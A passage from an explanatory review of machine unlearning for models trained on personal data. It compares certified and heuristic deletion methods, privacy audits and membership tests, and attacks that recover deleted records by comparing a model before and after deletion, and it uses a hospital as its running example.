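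| 70 | 51.6% | 90.1% | 99.997% |
| 90 | 57.6% | 90.5% | 99.9999% |

The accuracy is excellent, but the certificates guarantee almost nothing. The network was also pre-trained, which keeps the two models close together and means that the guarantee does not cover the pre-training data. Using more blocks made little difference. With 32 blocks and an epsilon of 50, final accuracy was 89.6%, and the whole procedure took 108 seconds instead of 91.

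At a given epsilon, the block method preserves more accuracy than adding noise to all weights at once. After all fives were removed from a digit classifier with 4.4 million weights, test accuracy was 88.1% with the block method and 14.2% with noise on all weights at once, both at an epsilon of 75. Retraining gave 89.3%.

For ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the estimated distance was 50 and the epsilon was 165,000. Across ten experiments that each removed one class, unlearning averaged 83.8% accuracy after less than a minute of computing, compared with 85.3% after 44 minutes of retraining. With that much noise, the two distributions can still differ by more than 160,000 nats, about five times the 33,400 nats that Golatkar and colleagues reported for Fisher forgetting in 2019. The speed and accuracy therefore come without a meaningful guarantee, and any evidence of forgetting has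 to come from attacks on the finished model.

### Starting from a model trained with noise

Other methods limit the starting gap by adding noise during the original training. *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses noisy gradient descent for this training, which gives the model a DP guarantee with some initial epsilon. When a patient leaves, the hospital runs more noisy steps on the retained data, and each step lowers the epsilon for her deletion. The initial epsilon can therefore be much larger than the target, but the larger it is, the more steps unlearning takes. For a batch of deletions, the initial epsilon has to hold for the whole batch.

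*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the analysis to training on small batches. When the loss is strongly convex, each gradient step multiplies the distance between two models by a factor c, which is one minus the step size times the minimum curvature. Each step also multiplies the bound on the privacy loss by c². If c is 0.99, the bound drops to a hundredth of its starting value after 230 steps. Regehr and colleagues class this as a guarantee that assumes convexity.

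*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) reports how much accuracy is lost when steps do shrink the gap by a fixed factor. It covers 100 requests, each to delete all of one writer's records, at an epsilon of 0.5. With 51 steps per request, a quarter of the length of full training, accuracy fell by about one percentage point. With 5 steps, accuracy was 81.0%. Increasing the number of steps from about 15 to 51 made it possible to halve epsilon at the same accuracy.

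In a deep network, the training steps don't necessarily bring models closer together. *Langevin Unlearning* has a version for non-convex losses, but it relies on the distribution that noisy training settles into. Koloskova and colleagues explain that this distribution has to satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, which roughly rules out separate regions that the noise rarely moves the model between. The hospital also has to know the smoothness constant L to set the noise. Networks with the common ReLU units aren't smooth, and for most others nobody can compute L. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) applies the method to the language model GPT-2 anyway, and tests the result with attacks.

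Mu and Klabjan's *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) returns to a checkpoint that the hospital saved during the original training and continues from there on the retained data. The two runs have had less time to diverge at the checkpoint than at the end. The method allows non-convex losses, but it assumes plain gradient descent, with noise added to the published weights, and again requires a known smoothness constant. The required noise grows exponentially with that constant because the difference between the runs can compound at each step, just as a factor of 1.1 per step became 14,000.

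### Public data and the assumptions compared

A hospital could also mix in records that nobody will ask it to delete. Adding 90,000 public records to its 10,000 private ones reduces each patient's share of the average gradient from 1/10,000 to 1/100,000. *Unlearning with Asymmetric Sources* (2026) applies this idea to Langevin unlearning and finds that public data make unlearning more efficient without additional noise. However, the model is less accurate when the public and private data differ a lot, as they might if the hospital added text from the web.

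The public part may not be safe from deletion requests. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks for language models, points out that people already want data removed from models trained on supposedly public web pages. If those pages were truly public, there would be nothing to unlearn. The same objection applies to the pre-trained networks in the experiments above.

| Method | What the certificate assumes |
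|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning with clipping | Nothing about the loss or the original training, but the noise must match the theorem |
| Noisy fine-tuning in subspaces | The estimated distance from ten pairs of runs holds for the actual request and is spread evenly over the blocks |
| Langevin unlearning | Noisy training from the start, a known smoothness constant, and either strong convexity or the isoperimetric condition |
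| Noisy stochastic gradient descent | Noisy training from the start, a known smoothness constant and strong convexity |
| *Rewind-to-Delete* | Gradient descent with noise on the published weights, and a known smoothness constant |
| Langevin unlearning with public data | The conditions for Langevin unlearning, and a public part that nobody asks to delete |

Only the first row covers an ordinary deep network without further conditions, and its noise also destroys more of the original model than the noise in any other row.

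### Training privately from the start

Golatkar and colleagues turned to a weaker condition because they thought DP would reduce the accuracy of deep networks too much. Experiments by Koloskova and colleagues seem to confirm this. They trained the head of their CIFAR-100 network with DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. Even with further training on the retained data, the network did not exceed 20% accuracy within 50 epochs.

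But this was a test of group privacy, which is far more demanding than ordinary DP for one record. The guarantee had to cover 250 records at once with an epsilon of 50, which leaves each record an epsilon of 0.2. For k records, the group delta is k · e^(kε) · δ, where ε and δ are the per-record values, so each record also needed a delta of around 10⁻²⁹.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, is a better measure of how much ordinary DP reduces a model's quality. Google trained this billion-parameter language model privately from the first step, with an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of about 10⁻¹⁰, and judged it roughly as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. Private training can therefore produce a usable language model, which was far from clear in 2019, but the loss in quality is still large.

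VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a patient's text fills five sequences, group privacy gives her an epsilon of 10 and a delta of about 0.00001. At ten sequences, epsilon is 20 and delta exceeds 0.5, which leaves no meaningful guarantee. *Position* still makes a case for DP, because developers can't identify the data that need protection if they can't tell which data are public.

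Limiting how much each person contributes makes the groups smaller. In the experiment with 100 writers, a private model that used at most 34 records per writer (30% of the data) was about as accurate as the unlearning method with five steps per request. The private model needed no update when a writer left.

*DP2Unlearning* (2025), by Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, trains a language model with DP and keeps it as a starting point for later deletions. When someone asks for deletion, the developer fine-tunes this private model on the retained data without noise, which restores much of the accuracy lost to DP. The fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set, so the private model's epsilon carries over to the result. In the experiments, the updated model performed about as well as a retrained one with roughly half the computation. The epsilon still has to cover everyone who leaves, so a hospital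 that expects a hundred deletions still needs group privacy, although noise is added only when training the starting model, not when fine-tuning the one it publishes.

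## What audits of unlearned models show

A certificate gives an upper bound on epsilon, and attacks can give a lower bound. If an attacker recognises updated models more often than a given epsilon allows, the true epsilon must be larger. Auditors already test differentially private training this way, and in July 2026 Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted the idea to unlearning.

### Turning correct guesses into a lower bound

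The audit works as follows.

1. The auditor sets aside some batches of records as candidates, picks half of them at random, and trains a model on the retained data plus the chosen half.
2. The auditor runs the unlearning update to remove the chosen half again.
3. From the finished model's predictions, the auditor guesses which candidate batches the model has forgotten and which it never saw. The auditor may abstain on doubtful ones.
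4. The auditor repeats all this with fresh random choices and counts the correct guesses.

To guess well, the auditor first does practice runs to measure how confident an updated model usually is about each record, both when the record was unlearned and when it was never in the training data. The auditor fits a bell curve to each case, then checks which curve better matches a new model's confidence on that record. A poor fit makes the guesses worse but can't make the final bound wrong.

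Suppose there are six candidate batches. There are 20 ways to choose three of them, so a blind guess names the right half one time in 20. As with Anna and Ben, two models that have forgotten different halves can be at most 2ε apart when delta is zero. The auditor can then be entirely right with probability at most

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19).

With epsilon at 1, the chance of a perfect run is 28%, and ten in a row would happen less than once in 300,000 attempts. The auditor rejects every epsilon that would give the observed score a chance of 5% or less. Ten perfect runs rule out any epsilon below about 2.0, and a hundred rule out any below about 3.2. Using more batches allows higher bounds because a perfect run is less likely to happen by luck. With 100 batches, ten perfect runs rule out any epsilon below 34.

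### Noise without a guarantee

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several methods on a small image network with about 55% accuracy on CIFAR-100. For the heuristic methods, each of 4,500 candidate images was its own batch, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses in each of ten runs. The candidates were either a random sample or mostly from classes absent from the retained images. The share of correct guesses in the table follows from their formula.

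| Update | Lower bound on epsilon, random split | Lower bound, split by class | Correct guesses, random split | Accuracy on forgotten and on test images, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-style step plus Gaussian noise | 142.5 | 10 | 71% | 67% and 51% |
| Fine-tuning on the retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 66% | 59% and 53% |
| Training in reverse on the forget set, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 66% | 59% and 54% |

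The method in the first row is certified for convex losses, but this network's loss isn't convex, so the certificate doesn't apply. The method's noise looks just like the noise in a certified method, yet it had the highest bound of all the methods tested, including those with no claimed guarantee. A network that had forgotten the images would be about as accurate on them as on test images, but this one was 16 percentage points more accurate on them.

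More noise hid the forgotten images but made the network less accurate. With five times as much noise, the bound fell to 28.5 and test accuracy fell to 42%. With ten times as much, the bound was 0.2 and test accuracy was only 19%.

A bound of 142.5 rules out any useful guarantee for the forget set as a whole, but it doesn't mean every forgotten image is exposed. Guessing correctly about a single image 71% of the time requires an epsilon of only about 0.9. The bound is high because the audit covers 2,250 deletions at once, and moderately good accuracy over thousands of guesses is very unlikely to be luck.

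The split by class shows why low accuracy on the forget set is poor evidence of forgetting. After reverse training and fine-tuning, the network classified only 2.5% of the forgotten images correctly, yet the audit gave a bound of 86. The network had mostly lost the ability to recognize those classes, but small differences in its confidence still revealed which images it had trained on.

Results also depend on the data. On a model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time, the bound was 0.17 for reverse training and 16 for fine-tuning alone.

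### A nominal epsilon of 100,000 and no detectable leak

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited the version of noisy fine-tuning that clips the weights, which Koloskova and colleagues proposed. They tried settings with nominal epsilons up to 100,000, and the audit's lower bound on epsilon was about zero in all of them.

The settings of the run with the largest epsilon suggest why. Each step clipped the weight vector to a length of 0.225, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight. The network has about 270,000 weights, so the noise vector was about 0.52 long. Clipping the sum back to 0.225 at the next step kept only about 40% of what remained of the original model. Ten such steps leave about a ten-thousandth of it, and the run had 4,041 steps. The certificate does not account for this shrinkage because it has to cover the worst pair of models at every step. A nominal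 epsilon can therefore be far above any leak an attacker could find, but in this run the safety comes from destroying the original model.

The gap between 142.5 and zero partly reflects the different designs of the two audits. For the clipping method, the auditor had only six batches of 750 images, so even 100 perfect runs would have given a bound of only 3.2. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited reverse training with batches of 500 images, the bound for that method fell from as much as 90 to at most 1.3. They chose large batches for certified methods because smaller ones gave too weak a signal to beat chance. That weak signal suggests that certified methods leak less, but how much less is unknown.

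A model can also pass the audit without a valid certificate. In one test, the clipping method used far less noise than its theorem requires, yet an auditor who judged six batches separately still got a bound of only 0.112 after the first step. *Rewind-to-Delete*, another certified method, had low bounds too, but the network in that test was only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that an audit could reveal.

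The gap between the nominal epsilon and the audited lower bound is smaller for simple models with convex losses, where the auditor can inspect the weights directly. For a linear regression with noise added once to its weights, the lower bound was about 2.5 at a nominal epsilon of 10 and 4.4 at 20.

### What the bound leaves open

The main test assumes that delta is zero, whereas every certificate based on Gaussian noise has a positive delta. Sarmasarkar and colleagues extended their formula to positive deltas, but with 4,500 batches, even a delta of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the extended formula useless.

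A simpler argument avoids the problem for the highest bound, 142.5. All ten runs had the same retained data, so they shared a retraining reference that contains no information about the auditor's random choice. Under a certificate, the probability of a given score is at most e^ε times its probability by chance, plus δ. The score behind the highest bound would occur by chance less than once in 10¹²⁰ attempts. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a run would therefore reach it at most about once in 100,000 attempts, and an average that high over ten runs rules out such a certificate.

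A low bound is much weaker evidence, since a better attack might raise it. In the neural network tests, the auditor looked only at predictions on the candidate images, but a certificate also covers anything someone could read from the weights.

The audit also needs far more access than a patient or regulator would normally have. The auditor has to know the starting weights and the order of the training data, and be able to repeat training and unlearning at will. The audits of heuristic methods took 50 practice runs and ten test runs each, at 45 minutes to an hour per run. A hospital that adopted unlearning because it lacked the resources to retrain its model once would probably lack the resources for such an audit.

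### Why passing a membership test doesn't show forgetting

Most evaluations of heuristic unlearning use a less compute-intensive test, running a membership inference attack on the updated model and counting a record as forgotten if the attack classifies it as a non-member.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, showed how much an audit's result depends on the attack used. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each network, they separately unlearned 40 sets of 200 images, all from one class, which gave 10,240 updated models. Before any unlearning, two attacks were each right more than 78% of the time. After the best heuristic updates, the accuracy of the usual attack, which applies one rule to all images, fell below 55%. The other attack fits a separate rule to each image, using 128 models that had unlearned it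 and 128 that had never been trained on it. This attack was significantly stronger, and it showed that many of the methods gave less protection than they had appeared to, or none.

An attack that applies a single rule to every picture can miss errors in unlearning. Suppose retrained models are 95% confident about a typical picture and 20% confident about an unusual one, while the updated model is 60% confident about both. Its average of 60% is close to the retrained average of 57.5%, so the usual attack detects little. Comparing the models on each picture shows that the update lowered confidence in the first too far and that the model still retains information about the second.

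Hayes and colleagues found that models unlearn different records at different rates. No matter when the hospital stops the update, some patients' records will have been unlearned too much and others too little. A simple method for choosing a separate stopping point for each record didn't improve protection.

In *SMI*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe another weakness of the usual attack. It learns to tell members from records that the model never saw, but forgotten records may resemble neither. Suppose a retrained model would be 60% confident about Anna's diagnosis, and reverse training has pushed the updated model's confidence down to 5%. An attack that looks for high confidence will call Anna a non-member, and the hospital will report success, even though the 5% is a clear sign that someone tampered with her record. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*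 (2025) separates the question of whether the model still contains a record from whether an observer can tell that it once did, and Anna's hospital might pass only the first test.

Sun and colleagues support their argument with a theorem that gives an upper bound on the attack's error. The bound gains an extra term that grows as the forgotten records become less like the data the attack learned from. They conclude that the bias is unavoidable, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. The theorem shows only that a membership test loses its guarantee on forgotten records.

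The proposed replacement treats the network's internal responses to the forgotten records as a mixture. One part resembles its responses to members and the other its responses to records it never saw, and the estimated share of the second part is the forgetting rate. This method takes no additional training, and it outperformed the membership attacks in the paper's experiments. But a rate of 90% could mean that the model has mostly forgotten every record, or that it still fully remembers one in ten. The method also assumes that forgotten records lie between the other two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that they may lie somewhere else.

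### Forged training records

A good audit of an unlearning algorithm doesn't prove that the hospital used that algorithm on the model it published. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that the published weights can't prove this either, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

Neural networks usually train on small batches, and each step depends only on the batch's average gradient. Many batches have nearly the same average, just as patients aged 30 and 50 have the same mean age as patients aged 35 and 45. Suppose the hospital keeps a training log that lists the batch used in each step and the weights before and after it. To fake a deletion, the hospital replaces every logged batch that contains the patient's record with one that doesn't but has almost the same average gradient. An inspector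 who recomputes each step has to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. The forged log therefore passes the inspection, although the model hasn't changed.

Researchers originally proposed such logs to protect model owners against theft. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to invent an entire training history, but a hospital that wants to avoid unlearning already has a real one and needs to alter only a few steps. Thudi and colleagues proved that suitable replacement batches exist under realistic assumptions, and found them for standard models and datasets.

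"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning has a clear meaning only as a property of an algorithm, and that definitions based on the resulting weights contradict themselves. This is convincing against any definition that compares one set of weights with another, but less convincing against certified unlearning, which compares probabilities. If a hospital leaves its model unchanged after a patient asks for their record to be deleted, it isn't enough that retraining without the record could have produced the same weights. Retraining would have to produce them about as often as the original training does.

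Thudi and colleagues reply that one could choose the batches so that the frequencies match too. But that would change the training procedure, and a certificate normally fixes the reference procedure in advance. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but also ask for a check that the owner ran the certified algorithm.

### When proof of deletion is itself a leak

The hospital could try to build evidence of deletion into the model. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) do this for language models in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. They assume that the company running the model keeps both the original and the updated version. The company can then measure how much less likely the updated model is to produce a given answer. If this gap is large for the forgotten texts and small for the retained ones, the company has a record of what it changed.

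Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap, so Tiwary and colleagues added a training stage called GapWiden. It continues until the words of a forgotten answer are, on average, about 400 times less likely than before, while the probabilities of retained answers stay nearly the same.

The wider gap also makes the deletion more visible to outsiders. An attacker who sees only the answers can look for refusals, repetition and other odd behaviour. In one example, the model answered a question about a deleted author's prizes with "I'm not sure I can answer that." A reader may suspect that the author asked for deletion. Tiwary and colleagues measured how well an attacker could rank answers to separate those about deleted people from those about people the model had never seen. They scored this as distance from chance, on a scale of 0 to 0.5. GapWiden raised the score from 0.11 to 0.26 for one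 method and from 0.10 to 0.30 for another.

The proposed remedy, GapVeil, hides the gap while the system answers questions. The original model drafts an answer, and the system compares how likely each of the two models is to produce it. If the gap is too large, the system discards the draft and asks the original model for another without the rejected words, up to three times. With this filter, the attacker scored between 0.11 and 0.15 on all eleven unlearning methods tested, compared with scores as high as 0.37 without it.

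The filter hides the data without removing them, because the original model still generates every answer. Tiwary and colleagues warn that their approach depends on keeping the weights secret. If the weights leaked, the gap could help an attacker recover exactly the texts people wanted deleted. The filter can also reduce quality. On a benchmark of news articles, the average score for retained knowledge dropped from 0.57 to 0.38.

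The filter can also replace facts with false claims. In response to a question about whether a geologist held a teaching post, the original model's answer named her university, but the filtered system's answer said she had no ties to any institution. She is a fictional character from a test set, but the same error with a real person would produce a false statement about them.

Only the company can compute the gap, so the person who asked for deletion has to trust its report. A company that trains a model to show a gap proves only that it did so, not that the record's influence is gone. Tiwary and colleagues concede that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate deletion to an outsider.

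Proof and privacy conflict less than they seem to. A patient can still check that a certified model no longer behaves as if it contained her record, because a model that never saw the record would pass the same check. The model reveals her request only if it shows a sign that appears specifically after deletion. Membership tests are an unreliable way to make the patient's check, so stronger proof has to come from outside the model. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would let an inspector confirm that the hospital ran the unlearning program it claims to have run. The model would then need no mark of the deletion, but the hospital would still have to keep the proof from anyone who shouldn't know about the request.

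## Who is protected, and what comparing two models reveals

Even if the hospital's certificate is correct and an inspector has confirmed that the hospital ran the certified program, the guarantee covers only the patients who leave, and only in the model the hospital publishes after they leave. A patient who leaves may lose that protection if somebody kept a copy of the earlier model.

### Records that lose their cover

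Deleting one patient's record can weaken the privacy of the patients who stay. Suppose Anna and Ben are the only patients with a certain rare disease. An attacker who studies the model's predictions will struggle to tell whether Anna's record was in the training data, because Ben's record alone would have produced similar predictions. Once Ben's record is deleted, everything the model has learned about the disease comes from Anna's, so the attacker can more easily tell that hers was used.

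Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that this happens in image networks. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and used them to measure how easily a membership inference attack could identify each image as training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new networks on the rest, and repeated the attack. The table shows the share of training images that the attack identified when it was allowed one false alarm per 10,000 images outside the training data.

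| Images under attack | Share identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before the removal | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 less exposed images, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000 images, after the removal | 0.6% |

The last figure rose from 0.1% because the removal also made the remaining images about six times easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, since removing one layer of exposed records exposes another.

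The researchers tested several other explanations. Chance could not account for the result, because two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset could not account for it either, because removing 5,000 random images made almost no difference. Filling the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 left the remaining CIFAR-10 images as exposed as before, which counts against the idea that the networks had a limited capacity to memorise and the removal had freed up room for new images. The effect also survived the removal of 5,275 duplicates.

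The best explanation is that unusual records hide other records close to them. For the ten images whose exposure rose most, the attack's accuracy went from 71% to 90% when all 5,000 images were removed. Removing 25 images, chosen separately for each target, raised it to 82%. For ten random targets, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 67% to 71%. So a few departures would hardly change most people's exposure, but someone with an unusual record might depend on a handful of similar people staying for protection.

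This matters more if the people who leave are not a random sample. Patients who learn that their records are exposed have the most reason to ask for deletion, and deleting exposed records is what exposes others. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker who controls the right records could request deletions selectively to expose a particular person. An audit that finds Anna safe today is therefore only weak evidence that she will be safe after the next deletion.

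DP covers this case because its guarantee must hold for every dataset, including the one without Ben. If Anna's epsilon was 1 before he left, it is still 1 when the hospital reruns the same private training without him. Her actual exposure may rise, but it can't exceed the limit set by epsilon.

Later experiments suggest a broader effect, though the evidence is weaker. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 before and after retraining without the forget set. The share of retained images that the attack correctly called members rose from about 80% to just over 90%. That share doesn't count false alarms, so it would also rise if the attack called more images members overall. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, used a measure that counts both missed members and false alarms.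 For a similar network, the attack's accuracy on retained and unseen images rose only from 84.2% to 85.8% when the attacker switched from the original model to the retrained one. Accuracy rose much more when the attacker used both models together.

### Two exact means and one patient's age

The mean age of the hospital's patients shows why a second model can reveal so much. The hospital publishes a mean of 40 for 10,000 patients. One patient asks for deletion, and the hospital publishes the exact new mean, 399,910/9,999, for the remaining 9,999. Anyone who has both figures can multiply each mean by its count and subtract:

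10,000 × 40 − 9,999 × (399,910/9,999) = 400,000 − 399,910 = 90.

Comparing the two means reveals that the patient who left was 90 years old, even though the hospital deleted her record perfectly, with an unlearning epsilon of zero. An observer who saw only one of the means, and knew nothing about the other patients, could not have worked out her age. The certificate covers only the second mean by itself, so it does not limit what someone can learn by comparing it with the first.

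Under DP's composition rule, when a procedure publishes several results about the same people, with fresh noise in each, their epsilons and deltas add up. Suppose the hospital adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 19 days to each mean, which gives each release an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million. For a patient whose record stays in the dataset, the two releases together have an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of two in a million.

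The patient who left is better protected than the general rule implies, because the second mean doesn't depend on her. If her request didn't depend on the first published mean, her epsilon for the pair remains 1. Requests that react to published models need a separate analysis. The subtraction now gives her age with a typical error of about 750 years, because it multiplies the noise in each mean by roughly 10,000. Even an observer who knew the age of every remaining patient would be off by about 530 years.

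### What attackers recover from two models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested the same weakness in trained models. Their attacker can send a person's record to the model before and after a deletion and compare the predicted probabilities. To learn how a deletion changes these probabilities, the attacker trains substitute models on similar data, deletes records from them, and trains a classifier to distinguish deleted records from records the models were never trained on.

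The results below are for full retraining after deleting a single record. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and data | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, incomes | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression, Instagram data from New York | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
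| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The first two rows are the most worrying because the deletion itself created the leak. These models barely memorised their training data, and an ordinary membership attack on them did no better than guessing. Deletion did not create a leak for the handwritten digits, presumably because adding or removing one digit hardly changes such a model.

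Deleting people's records in groups partly protects each person. When Chen and colleagues removed 0.2% of the training records at once, the attack's score against logistic regression fell from 0.97 to 0.84. Publishing only the predicted label, without probabilities, brought the attack close to guessing, although other researchers have shown that attackers can partly reconstruct the probabilities from labels.

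Membership is only one bit of information. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recovered whole records from linear models, using the weights before and after full retraining. Let x be the deleted patient's features, β⁺ the weights trained with her record and β⁻ the weights trained without it. For least squares with a penalty on large weights, the two are related by

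C(β⁺ − β⁻) = α · x,

where C is a matrix that describes how the features vary together in the training data, and α is the error that the new model makes on her outcome. The attacker doesn't have the training data but can estimate C from public records of similar people. Multiplying the change in the weights by C gives her features up to the unknown factor α. Linear models normally include a constant feature that equals 1 for everyone, so dividing by that entry removes α.

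For example, suppose the hospital predicts how many days 10,000 patients will stay from their age and blood pressure. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average and are uncorrelated, so C is about 10,000 times the identity matrix. After a deletion, the constant term, the weight on age and the weight on blood pressure fall by 0.0002, 0.0006 and −0.0002. Multiplying by 10,000 gives (2, 6, −2), and dividing by the first entry gives (1, 3, −1), so the patient's age was three standard deviations above average and her blood pressure one below. The factor of 2 is her prediction error in days, and adding it to the model's prediction for her gives the length of her stay.

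On income data from three American states, Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records almost perfectly, even though membership attacks on just one of these models performed close to chance. For other losses, they approximated the change in the weights with the Newton step that certified methods use, then solved for the deleted record's gradient. This attack was less exact, but it still recovered recognisable photographs from a logistic regression on CIFAR-10. If several people's records are deleted at once, the change in the weights mixes them together, which makes the attack harder.

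Language models can leak text in a similar way. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two of them, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, then repeated the fine-tuning without 10% of the texts. Their attacker knows the beginning of a deleted passage and wants the rest. At each word, the attacker computes

log q = log p_after + w · (log p_before − log p_after),

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the two models give to a candidate word, and w is greater than 1. The formula exaggerates the difference that the deleted texts made. Suppose the earlier model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.2 and "pain" 0.3, while the later model gives them 0.05 and 0.3. The earlier model alone would choose "pain". With w at 2, the scores are 0.2²/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.3²/0.3 = 0.3, so the attacker chooses "asthma".

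The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest of a deleted text exactly. The medical records were artificial.

| Model and texts | Later model only | Earlier model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, news | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama2-7B, news | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Retraining worked well against an attacker who saw only the later model. For Llama2-7B and the medical records, most of the leak came from the earlier model, and the later model added to it. With Phi-1.5, adding the later model more than doubled the number of texts recovered. The advantage of having both models shrank when the earlier model had trained for longer and memorised more.

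Comparing two models also makes it easier to identify people whose data was retained. Xue and colleagues consider an attacker who has 5% of the training data deleted and then compares the model's confidence before and after. Confidence barely changes on retained images, because the network has memorised them, but it shifts on images the network never saw. On CIFAR-10, this attack was 93.9% accurate, while attacks using one model reached at most 85.8%.

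That result may overstate the danger, because the retrained network's accuracy on new images had dropped from 81% to 67%, far more than one would expect from losing 5% of the data. Poor training alone would shift the second model's confidence on unseen images. But on photographs of house numbers, where accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, the attack was 82% accurate with both models and 70% with one. Some of this gain has little to do with deletion, because a second model trained on the same people gives the attacker more evidence about them even if nobody's data has been deleted, as composition predicts.

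Better unlearning doesn't stop someone from learning about deleted records by comparing the models before and after deletion, and may make the comparison more revealing. Fu and colleagues built an attack that classifies records as deleted, retained or never seen. It was more successful against full retraining and SISA than against two of the three approximate methods they tried. Those two methods left some of the deleted records' influence, so the records looked more like retained ones.

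### When noise protects the pair

Noise can protect each release and still fail to protect the pair. Suppose the hospital draws its 19 days of noise once and adds the same draw, z, to both means. Each mean on its own is as private as before, and the second is distributed exactly as it would be without the patient who left. But the subtraction now gives

10,000 × (40 + z) − 9,999 × (399,910/9,999 + z) = 90 + z,

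so the observer learns her age to within a few weeks. With a fresh draw for each mean, the error was 750 years.

The certified method of Guo and colleagues uses the same noise for both models, because it draws noise only once, during the original training. The certificate for the updated model is valid, but the difference between the two published models is the Newton step used to delete the patient's data. An observer who can estimate the curvature of the loss from public data can use that step to estimate the deleted patient's gradient. In logistic regression, that gradient is a multiple of her features, apart from a small correction for the regularization penalty.

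Other methods publish the first model without noise and add noise only to the second, to mask the error left by the update. A more accurate update needs less noise, so the noise hides less when someone compares the two models.

Huang and Canonne give a composition rule for several updated models that a hospital publishes together. Any such rule depends on how the releases share their randomness, as the two means with shared noise show. The original model also needs its own guarantee.

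If the original training was private, releasing both models can be safe for the deleted patient without adding noise again. Suppose the hospital starts from the private model and continues training on the retained data, without using the deleted record or anything else computed from it. The second model is then a function of the first model, the retained data and some new randomness. Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, so an observer who already knows the retained data learns no more about the deleted patient from both models than from the first alone. The means with shared noise don't meet this condition, because the hospital can't find z in the first published mean without using her age. The patients who stay don't get the same protection, since the second model uses their records again without noise.

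In experiments, private training stops these attacks, but results differ on how much it harms the model. Chen and colleagues trained both versions of a logistic regression with DP, and the attack's score fell from about 0.97 to about 0.5, even at an epsilon of 4.64. Xue and colleagues also reduced their attack almost to guessing, but the networks' accuracy on new images fell by 33% to 43%. Fu and colleagues found a better balance with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but dropout has no proven limit on what an attacker can learn.

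Wu and colleagues added noise during the language models' second round of training. Enough noise reduced the attack's success to roughly what it achieved with the earlier model alone, but by then the later model was hardly better on the retained texts than a model without any fine-tuning. Adding noise to the later model can't reduce the attack's success further, because the attacker still has the earlier one.

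The simplest defence is to publish no second model. If the original model is private enough to cover the expected deletions, the hospital can leave it unchanged, and Heinzler and colleagues note that this trivially prevents attacks that compare models. It also protects the patients who stay, but group privacy requires heavier noise.

### Whether the earlier model counts

Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, leave before-and-after comparisons out of their definition of deletion, so their attacker sees only what the hospital releases after a deletion request. They argue that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover comparison attacks, because these attacks rely on information published before the request. There is a practical case for this view, since a hospital can't recall weights that strangers have already downloaded. A definition that held the hospital responsible for those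 weights would make deletion impossible for most existing models.

But the attacker also needs the second model, which the hospital publishes after the request. In the mean-age example, the first figure alone did not reveal the patient's age. In the experiments with decision trees and linear regression, attacks on a single model performed about as well as guessing. These people became exposed because they asked for deletion and the hospital updated its model in response, so they would have been safer if they had not asked.

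The pair of models also differs from what would have existed if the patient had never taken part. Both models would then have been trained on the same retained data, so comparing them could have revealed nothing about her. The certificate makes the second model look as though it was trained without her data, but it can't hide her influence on the change from the first model to the second.

How much this matters depends on who kept the earlier model. If its weights were downloadable, anyone may have a copy. If the hospital only answers queries, the attacker must have queried the model about the right person before the deletion and saved the answers. The hospital can then reduce the risk by withholding probabilities and processing deletion requests in batches, though patients will wait longer. If the original weights are public and were trained without DP, a patient should know before she requests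 deletion that even a perfect deletion may reveal that her data was in the training set.

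## Repeated requests and requests that react to published models

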